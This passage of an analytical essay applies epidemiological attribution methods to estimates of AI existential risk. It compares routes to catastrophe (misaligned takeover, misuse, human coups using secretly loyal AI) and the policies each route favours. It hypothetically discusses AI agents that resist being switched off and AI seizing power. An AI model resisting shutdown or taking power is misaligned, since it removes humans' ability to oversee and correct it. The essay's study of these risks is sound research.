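- The radiation made all 24 cases happen five years earlier. Without it, 18 would still have occurred within the 20 years and 6 would have come later.

In the second story, radiation contributed to every case. Greenland and Robins call the 6 extra cases "excess cases" and all the cases that radiation contributed to "etiologic cases". A perfect comparison with unexposed soldiers would show the number of excess cases, but not which story was true.

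In the AI example, the 60% includes only excess catastrophes. AI might also have contributed to the other 2, perhaps by making them happen sooner. If AI never prevents a catastrophe, it could be a cause of anywhere from 60% to 100% of them.

AI's share of extinction risk also needs a deadline, such as 2100. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies and developed symptoms. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the attributable fraction over that period is zero. Humanity will also die out eventually, because the universe will become uninhabitable. Without a deadline, AI's share would therefore be zero even if AI killed everyone next year.

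### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

The hypothetical pandemic needed both the AI model and the political crisis. Suppose the risk of such a pandemic is 5% with both and zero if either is missing. AI's attributable fraction is then (5 − 0)/5, or 100%, and so is the crisis's. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to 200%.

Rothman and Greenland distinguish between sufficient and component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with the components as slices. Removing any one component prevents all the cases of disease that the set would have produced, so all of those cases can be attributed to each component.

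They give invented rates of head and neck cancer as an example.

| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink alcohol have 12 cases of cancer per 100,000 people per year. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some people would have avoided cancer by giving up either habit alone.

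The shares of a harm due to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a single case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left less than 40% to be explained. The estimate may well have been too high, but this argument didn't show it, because asbestos and cigarettes can together cause a worker's cancer, which then counts toward both shares. It is the same mistake to argue that if politics is responsible for 80% of the risk of nuclear war, AI can be responsible for at most 20%.

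When an outcome needs several causes together, the one that varies looks like "the" cause. Some chickens develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, because only one breed develops it. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed but uses two kinds of feed, will blame the corn. Similarly, people would blame AI for disasters if great powers were always in crisis but only a few groups had capable AI, and would blame the crises if everyone had capable AI but crises came and went. As Rothman and Greenland point out, the strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it needs are. AI that adds 3 percentage points to the risk in a tense decade might add almost nothing in a peaceful one.

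People who want shares that add up to 100% can divide the catastrophes by combinations of causes instead. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes one such method, which gives a weight to each class of causal pie. If 2 out of 10 catastrophes needed AI but no crisis, 3 needed a crisis but no AI, and 5 needed both, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. AI was necessary in 70% of the catastrophes and a crisis in 80%. There is no good reason to divide the 5 joint cases between AI and a crisis. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued that dividing up causation in this way is meaningless when several causes act together.

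### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, from *The Precipice*, applies this way of thinking to all threats to humanity's future. He borrowed it from global health, where researchers divide illness by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. A risk factor is something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could be one itself. Its contribution to the risk is:

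Pr(X, if F stays on its present course) − Pr(X, if F is as low as possible)

Here X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor. This is P1 − P0, except that the lowest achievable level of the factor replaces its complete absence.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if there were no chance of such a war. Since he puts the total risk at about 1 in 6, war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, more than all natural risks combined. Those points are already included in his estimates for engineered pandemics, AI and other dangers, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

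AI can be a risk factor as well as a danger in its own right. If a fifth of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics depended on AI, for example, AI would contribute about 0.7 percentage points there, on top of the 10 he gives to unaligned AI. Other risks can also contribute to an AI catastrophe. The entry on *compound existential risk* in an online encyclopedia describes how climate change could increase international tensions and set off an AI race. A catastrophe that followed would be due to both climate change and AI.

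In an appendix on combining risks, Ord shows that large risks interact in surprising ways. If two independent dangers have a 10% and a 90% chance of destroying humanity, the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller danger lowers the total by only 1 point, and removing the larger one lowers it by 81. These contributions add up to 82 points rather than 91, because in the other 9% of futures both dangers would have been fatal and removing only one would not have helped. This is overdetermination again, and it makes the shares add up to less than the whole. When catastrophe requires several causes together, the shares add up to more. With risks of 1% and 2%, the shortfall is only 0.02 points, which is negligible.

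*A Critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a training programme, praises this mathematics but finds no clear rule for using it alongside Ord's other ways of comparing risks. One person might prioritise AI because its direct risk is the largest, while another might prioritise nuclear war because it could come soon and leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Ord's formula settles part of this dispute by measuring both dangers on the same scale. But a vague factor such as "humanity doesn't care enough about existential risk" might account for most of the total.

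Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI can be a risk factor without being as capable as humans. Besides nuclear rivalry, lasting dictatorship and a careless AI race, they describe two routes through social media. Its algorithms spread misinformation, so fewer people accept vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic. The same algorithms encourage political polarisation, which makes it harder to pass laws against any large danger.

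By spreading misinformation, AI could be a but-for cause of a pandemic even if no AI helped make the virus. If enough people refused a vaccine because of what an algorithm had shown them, AI would have turned a containable outbreak into a catastrophe. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have no significant effect apart from this general damage to society's ability to respond.

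They present all this as a hypothesis, and their diagram shows which causes contribute to which effects, but not by how much. It suggests that someone who counts only takeover may be leaving something out, but not how large the omission is. Some of the effects could be tiny. They report that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. Later models need far more energy, but any increase in the risk of a climate catastrophe would still have to be estimated, because passing the raised-probability test doesn't show how large the increase is.

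In Kasirzadeh's account, many small harms are followed by a trigger, which may have nothing to do with AI. The collapse could then fail the proximate-cause test even if AI had done most of the damage.

### When AI only speeds things up

Paul Christiano raises a harder case, in which AI greatly accelerates technological change without killing anyone, and something else kills us soon afterwards. He wouldn't call this catastrophe "from AI", but he includes it in his 20% chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI.

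We can apply the tests to a hypothetical weapon that has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation within a few years of its discovery. Scientists would discover it in 2090 without AI, but in 2040 with AI.

| Deadline | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10% | 0% | 10 points (100%) |
| 2100 | 10% | 10% | 0 points (0%) |
| 2100, if faster change also leaves less time to prepare | 15% | 10% | 5 points (33%) |

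AI is clearly involved, but it is clearly not the proximate cause, since people fire the weapon. Whether it raises the probability of catastrophe depends on the deadline and on how much the lost time matters. Whether it passes the but-for test depends on how the test is worded. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause includes anything without which the event would not have happened "until some later time", so AI would be a cause of a catastrophe in 2042 even if the same thing would have happened without it in 2092. But AI fails the test if the question is whether a catastrophe would have happened by 2100 without it, because one would have happened in 2092.

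This is like the leukaemia example, except that the harm comes fifty years early instead of five. Greenland and Robins note that someone who falls ill earlier because of an exposure may lose many healthy years, even if they would have become ill anyway. A catastrophe in the 2040s instead of the 2090s would take up to fifty years of life from everyone alive, and many people would never be born.

Christiano's way of speaking is reasonable if the question is whether AI systems will turn against people. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know whether AI will make their children more likely to die young. His 20% doesn't measure AI's contribution either, because it includes every way that most humans could die in those ten years. AI's contribution would be that figure minus the risk over the same ten years without powerful AI. If the risk without it were 1%, AI would contribute 19 percentage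 points, so the subtraction hardly changes a figure as high as his. It would halve the figure of someone who put the risk with AI at 2%.

### What is the world without AI?

To calculate P0, we have to decide what the world without AI is like. Levine makes the equivalent point about deaths from obesity. These deaths might fall a great deal if people ate better and exercised, and by a different amount if surgeons removed their fat. A famine would also reduce obesity, but with very different effects on mortality. Levine argues that an attributable fraction is a poor guide to how much harm could be prevented unless we specify how the cause would be removed and what else would change.

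AI could be absent, or less dangerous, for equally different reasons. In this invented example, the risk with AI is always 5%.

| Comparison | Risk in that world | Due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever develops modern AI | 2% | 3 points (60%) |
| Great powers agree to stop AI at its present level | 1% | 4 points (80%) |
| A war destroys the factories that make AI chips | 6% | −1 point (−20%) |
| AI develops as expected, but with better safeguards | 3% | 2 points (40%) |

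The treaty lowers the risk by more than removing AI alone would, because governments that can agree on something so difficult are probably also less likely to fight. The war removes much of the danger from AI but adds other dangers. In the last row, AI still exists, and the 2 points measure only the part of the risk that comes from handling it badly. The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used a similar comparison, while the 2023 forecasting project compared the world with one where AI had stopped developing after 2022.

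A world that never invented machine learning is the hardest comparison to imagine, though it sounds the most natural. It would have different companies, wars and scientific discoveries, and forecasters have no experience of it. A world where AI development stopped at its present level is easier to picture, but comparing against it leaves out any risk that existing AI has already added.

### Should the risks that AI lowers be subtracted?

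AI could also prevent catastrophes, for example by helping scientists develop a vaccine in time. If 8 of 100 possible futures would end in an existential catastrophe without AI, AI might prevent 3 of those catastrophes but cause one in 10 other futures. A gross figure counts only the catastrophes that AI causes, which gives 10%. A net figure subtracts the ones it prevents, which gives 7%.

The attributable fraction uses the net figure. In the example, 15 of the 100 futures with AI end in catastrophe, so P1 − P0 is 15 − 8 = 7 points, or 47% of the 15. Yet AI caused at least 10 of the 15, or 67%. The earlier range of 60% to 100% therefore applies only if AI never prevents a catastrophe. Causal pies can also represent prevention. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* includes a pie that is complete only if the exposure is absent, as when a pandemic destroys civilisation because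 there is no AI to design a vaccine.

Most doom figures are gross, meaning that they don't subtract the catastrophes AI might prevent. For example, Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI causing a catastrophe, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey in which experts on average gave high-level machine intelligence an 18% chance of causing one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also take this approach. They acknowledge that AI could do a lot to help humanity respond to existential risks, but say they do not aim to assess its net effect.

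One reason to prefer a gross figure is that the harm and the benefit may come from different systems. Releasing an agent that resists being switched off is just as dangerous if another program designs vaccines, and society could have the vaccine program without the agent. A net figure of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that AI barely affects the risk or that it causes 30 catastrophes and prevents 30 others. Ord separates the two effects by contrasting risk factors with "security factors", which make an existential catastrophe less likely.

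The argument for a net figure is that a world without AI would also lack the protection AI provides. Levine warns against ranking causes by their attributable fractions without considering the risks and benefits of removing them. Ord makes a similar point about technology in general. He thinks that without further progress, natural dangers would probably end humanity after another few hundred thousand years, whereas better technology could let it survive for millions or even billions of years.

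Over a single century, though, protection against natural dangers would reduce risk very little, because a species that can expect to last 200,000 years faces a natural extinction risk of only about 1 in 2,000 per century. To make much difference to a doom figure, AI would have to reduce the risks that humans create. If it halved Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, it would prevent about 1.7 percentage points of risk. That would lower his gross 10% for AI to a net figure of about 8.3%, and a gross figure of 2.6% to only 0.9%.

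Only the catastrophes that AI prevents can be subtracted from the probability of catastrophe, not AI's other benefits, however large. Greaves mentions a proposal by Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt to use "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. AI might bring one about, perhaps by ending disease and poverty for good. The chance of such a future is a reason to accept some risk, but if the chance of ruin is 20%, it remains 20% even if there is also a 20% chance of a wonderful future.

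## What decisions depend on which routes are counted?

A charity considering funding alignment research needs a narrow figure that counts only misaligned takeover, the route such research is meant to block. If the charity puts takeover at 2.6%, even perfect alignment could lower the chance of doom by at most 2.6 percentage points, and probably by less, since some of the futures saved from takeover would still end in doom by another route. A legislature considering slowing AI down needs a broad figure, because a delay would also postpone AI-designed pathogens and AI-enabled coups.

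To decide how to divide its money, a government needs a separate probability for each route and an estimate of how much each measure would change it, and neither figure provides these. Suppose takeover has a 10% chance and misuse 1%, and another billion dollars would lower the first by 0.1 percentage points or the second by 0.3. The government should spend the billion on preventing misuse, although takeover is ten times as likely. It also has to consider harms that no doom figure includes. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would not add to the figure if humanity recovered, but preventing it would still justify a large biosecurity budget.

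Even people who fear only AI takeover can have reason to support different policies. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that slightly different stories of takeover suggest substantively different research and policy. For example, a plan for responding to near misses would be very useful if the first dangerous system will probably fail in public before a later one succeeds, but useless if the first attempt will succeed.

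### Measures that lower one risk and raise another

William MacAskill raised this problem in his criticism of the same book, which *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes. He wants many measures against takeover at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But he counts human coups among several other existential-level challenges, and says the best strategies against takeover ideally "shouldn't aggravate these other risks". Although he thinks a book about takeover can leave out the effects on other risks, a government choosing between the strategies has to consider them.

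One such strategy is to merge all Western work on advanced AI into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss how this would affect each risk.

- Takeover: Western companies would no longer skip safety work to beat one another. But they would also lose the incentive to expose flaws in one another's systems, and China might speed up in response.
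- Misuse: guards would have fewer systems to protect from thieves, though a single project would attract more serious attacks.
- Coups: no rival company would have the expertise to notice that someone had made the project's AI secretly loyal to them. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so its leaders could keep those systems to themselves.

They find the effect on takeover unclear and tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", because it concentrates power. The project could spread some of that power by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but its leaders could later withdraw permission, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling. Davidson has since guessed that a single project would lower the risk from misaligned AI and raise the risk of a human takeover. Someone who accepts that guess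 might therefore support the project if their doom figure counts only misaligned AI, and oppose it if the figure also counts human takeovers.

Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, has roughly the opposite effects. It makes a coup harder because the plotters' opponents can have strong AI too, though Amodei points out that the owners of the most chips would still have an advantage. It makes misuse easier because users can remove the safeguards. It may also make takeover more likely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the more groups can build frontier AI, the harder it is for all of them to agree to stop.

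The benefit for preventing coups might not last, either. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that the more widely dangerous AI spreads early on, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. If open models led to a few terrible attacks, frightened voters might accept the kind of surveillance that a future dictator would want.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rate four broad strategies by the risk that would remain under each. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship.

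| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

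Someone who considers only loss of control has no reason to prefer the American project to light regulation, since both rate "High". Counting misuse favours the American project, while counting war and lock-in favours light regulation. No strategy rates better than the halt in any column, so anyone who accepts the whole table should choose the halt whichever routes they count. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they advocate a halt. They also rate it on the assumption that countries manage to put it in place.

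In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith guesses that counting other risks from AI generally strengthens the case for slowing down, but he finds the effect on power concentration unclear. Within one country, a regulator can stop a dangerous project without owning any AI, just as aviation authorities certify planes without building them. But rival countries have no neutral body they would trust with their technical secrets, so a global slowdown might depend on one shared project, or on one military power strong enough to force the others to comply.

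Enforcement would also have to become stricter over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Reliably finding such projects would take surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, by an adviser to the US government on chip export controls, similarly argues that some hardware controls are justified but that their risks grow with their severity.

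Carlsmith also gives an example of a race between two countries, which can be extended to show how much scope matters. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you count only extinction and the rival is holding back, holding back is the better choice for you too, because rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%.

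Suppose you also count permanent world rule by the rival as doom, and that the rival has a 45% chance of ending up in charge if neither country rushes. Your total is then 55% if you hold back and still 50% if you rush. Counting the rival's rule has turned an argument for caution into an argument for racing. This extended calculation, which isn't Carlsmith's, treats rule by the rival as exactly as bad as extinction. Any single doom figure likewise treats all the outcomes it counts as equally bad.

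### Is a human takeover as bad as an AI takeover?

In the 2025 Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that today's models are kinder and more honest than most people because their developers reward them for it, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. But the fair comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a person who would. An AI that seizes power has failed to learn to accept human control, though it may still have learned good values in other respects. A person who seizes power over the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and could be vengeful or sadistic.

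He also gives reasons for doubt. Developers will probably train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Such systems might spend the future on things people would find almost worthless.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disputed his conclusion. One thought it correct if alignment is easy but wrong if alignment is hard, because the AI would then be more likely to take over and would have worse values when it did. Another objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A third replied that past conquerors needed other people, but a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might kill nearly all of humanity.

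The most serious objection to Davidson's view is that nobody can reverse extinction, whereas even a terrible regime might change while people are alive. This objection is much weaker if AI has made a dictatorship truly permanent.

This dispute affects how much alignment research is worth. One reader noted that the value of solving alignment depends on whether a world where humans control advanced AI is better than one where AI is in control. Another narrowed the comparison to worlds where alignment only just succeeds or only just fails, because extra research could change those. If the research saves the world from a misaligned AI but leaves an equally bad dictator in charge, the narrow figure falls but the outcome is no better.

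The opposite view, that a human takeover would be far less bad, also has an awkward consequence, because it can imply that a coup would be a good thing. A critic of Davidson's later work on coups supposed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If a coup also ended the race that makes AI takeover likely, it would raise the future's expected value whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%. But a coup in one country might not end an international race, and plotters with few people to check their AI could lose power to it.

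### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a doom figure of 20%. Ana gives 18% to misaligned takeover, 1% to misuse and 1% to coups that lead to permanent world rule. Ben gives 3% to takeover, 9% to misuse and 8% to such coups. To keep the sums simple, assume the routes never overlap and that Ana and Ben agree on what each measure would do. The effects in this table are invented.

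| Measure | Effect on each route | Ana's new total | Ben's new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alignment research | Takeover falls by a third | 14% | 19% |
| Screening of DNA orders, and faster vaccines | Misuse halves | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| Audits that look for hidden goals and secret loyalties | Takeover falls by a sixth, coups halve | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| One well-guarded AI project | Takeover falls by a third, misuse halves, coups double | 14.5% | 22.5% |
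| Open release of the strongest models | Takeover rises by a third, misuse doubles, coups halve | 26.5% | 26% |
| A long global pause | Takeover and misuse halve, coups rise by half | 11% | 18% |

If there were money for only one of the first two measures, Ana would choose alignment research and Ben would choose screening and vaccines. Each can see that the other's choice does some good, so they might compromise. Compromising on the single project would be harder, because it makes the world safer in Ana's view and more dangerous in Ben's.

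They both oppose open release, even though Ben worries about coups, because the extra misuse adds 9 points to his total and the drop in coups subtracts only 4. Someone who gave 18% to coups and 1% to each of the other routes would welcome open release, because it would cut their total to about 12%. So knowing that someone's figure is "mostly not takeover" isn't enough to predict their view, because reducing misuse and reducing coups can require opposite policies.

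The pause appeals to both, but Ben's support depends on how it works. If enforcing it gave one government enough power to double the risk of a coup, his total would rise to 22% and he would vote against it. Ana's total would be 11.5%, and she would still be strongly in favour.

Audits may be the easiest measure for them to agree on. Davidson expects that most measures against coups would also make AI takeover less likely. An auditor who searches a model for hidden loyalty to its maker might also find goals that nobody intended, and protecting the weights from tampering keeps out both human plotters and misaligned AI systems. Amodei hopes for similarly broad rules. Ma quotes him as saying that the right ones could address cyber, biological and alignment risks, limit the power of AI companies, and still leave room for open models.

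### Does "p(doom)" hide these disagreements?

Isaac King wants people who worry about AI to stop using the term "p(doom)". It can mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years or within 200, or the chance that we die if someone builds superintelligence. Each version depends on a different question, such as whether language models can lead to general intelligence or whether superintelligence would be hard to align, so people can argue without noticing that they mean different things. King's examples mostly concern dates and conditions, but the complaint applies equally to routes. One of King's readers added that the number doesn't specify what people do about the risk. A figure that assumes strong regulation could be much lower than one that assumes none, and quoting a single number makes the risk seem fixed whatever people do.

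Yudkowsky dislikes the question as well, though people often associate him with it. He would rather ask what minimum policy someone thinks would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of his objection, one commenter listed four events that people conflate under "p(doom)" and thought their probabilities were quite different: AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to AI takeover, and the loss of all value in the future. Another compared exchanging doom figures to two people telling each other the average of some numbers. If both say "seven", they will probably assume that they agree, even if their lists have no number in common. Ana and Ben could easily make this mistake.

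Yudkowsky's question would expose their disagreement much faster, since Ana might answer with a treaty to halt AI and Ben with a list of laws on DNA synthesis and military AI. But commenters objected that it doesn't specify whose policy, that several partial measures might work where no single one would, and that it treats prevention as all or nothing. Vaccines and screening don't "prevent" doom, but they lower Ben's total from 20% to 15.5%, and none of the other measures would lower it more.

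Other commenters defended asking for a number. One thought it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate when discussing the risk of AI takeover. Another thought it important to know whether someone expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades, but would ask that in words and let people answer "probably not". A rough figure shows how seriously someone takes the danger. Ana and Ben would both want their government to treat AI as one of its most urgent problems, and someone whose figure was 0.01% probably would not, whichever routes they had each counted.
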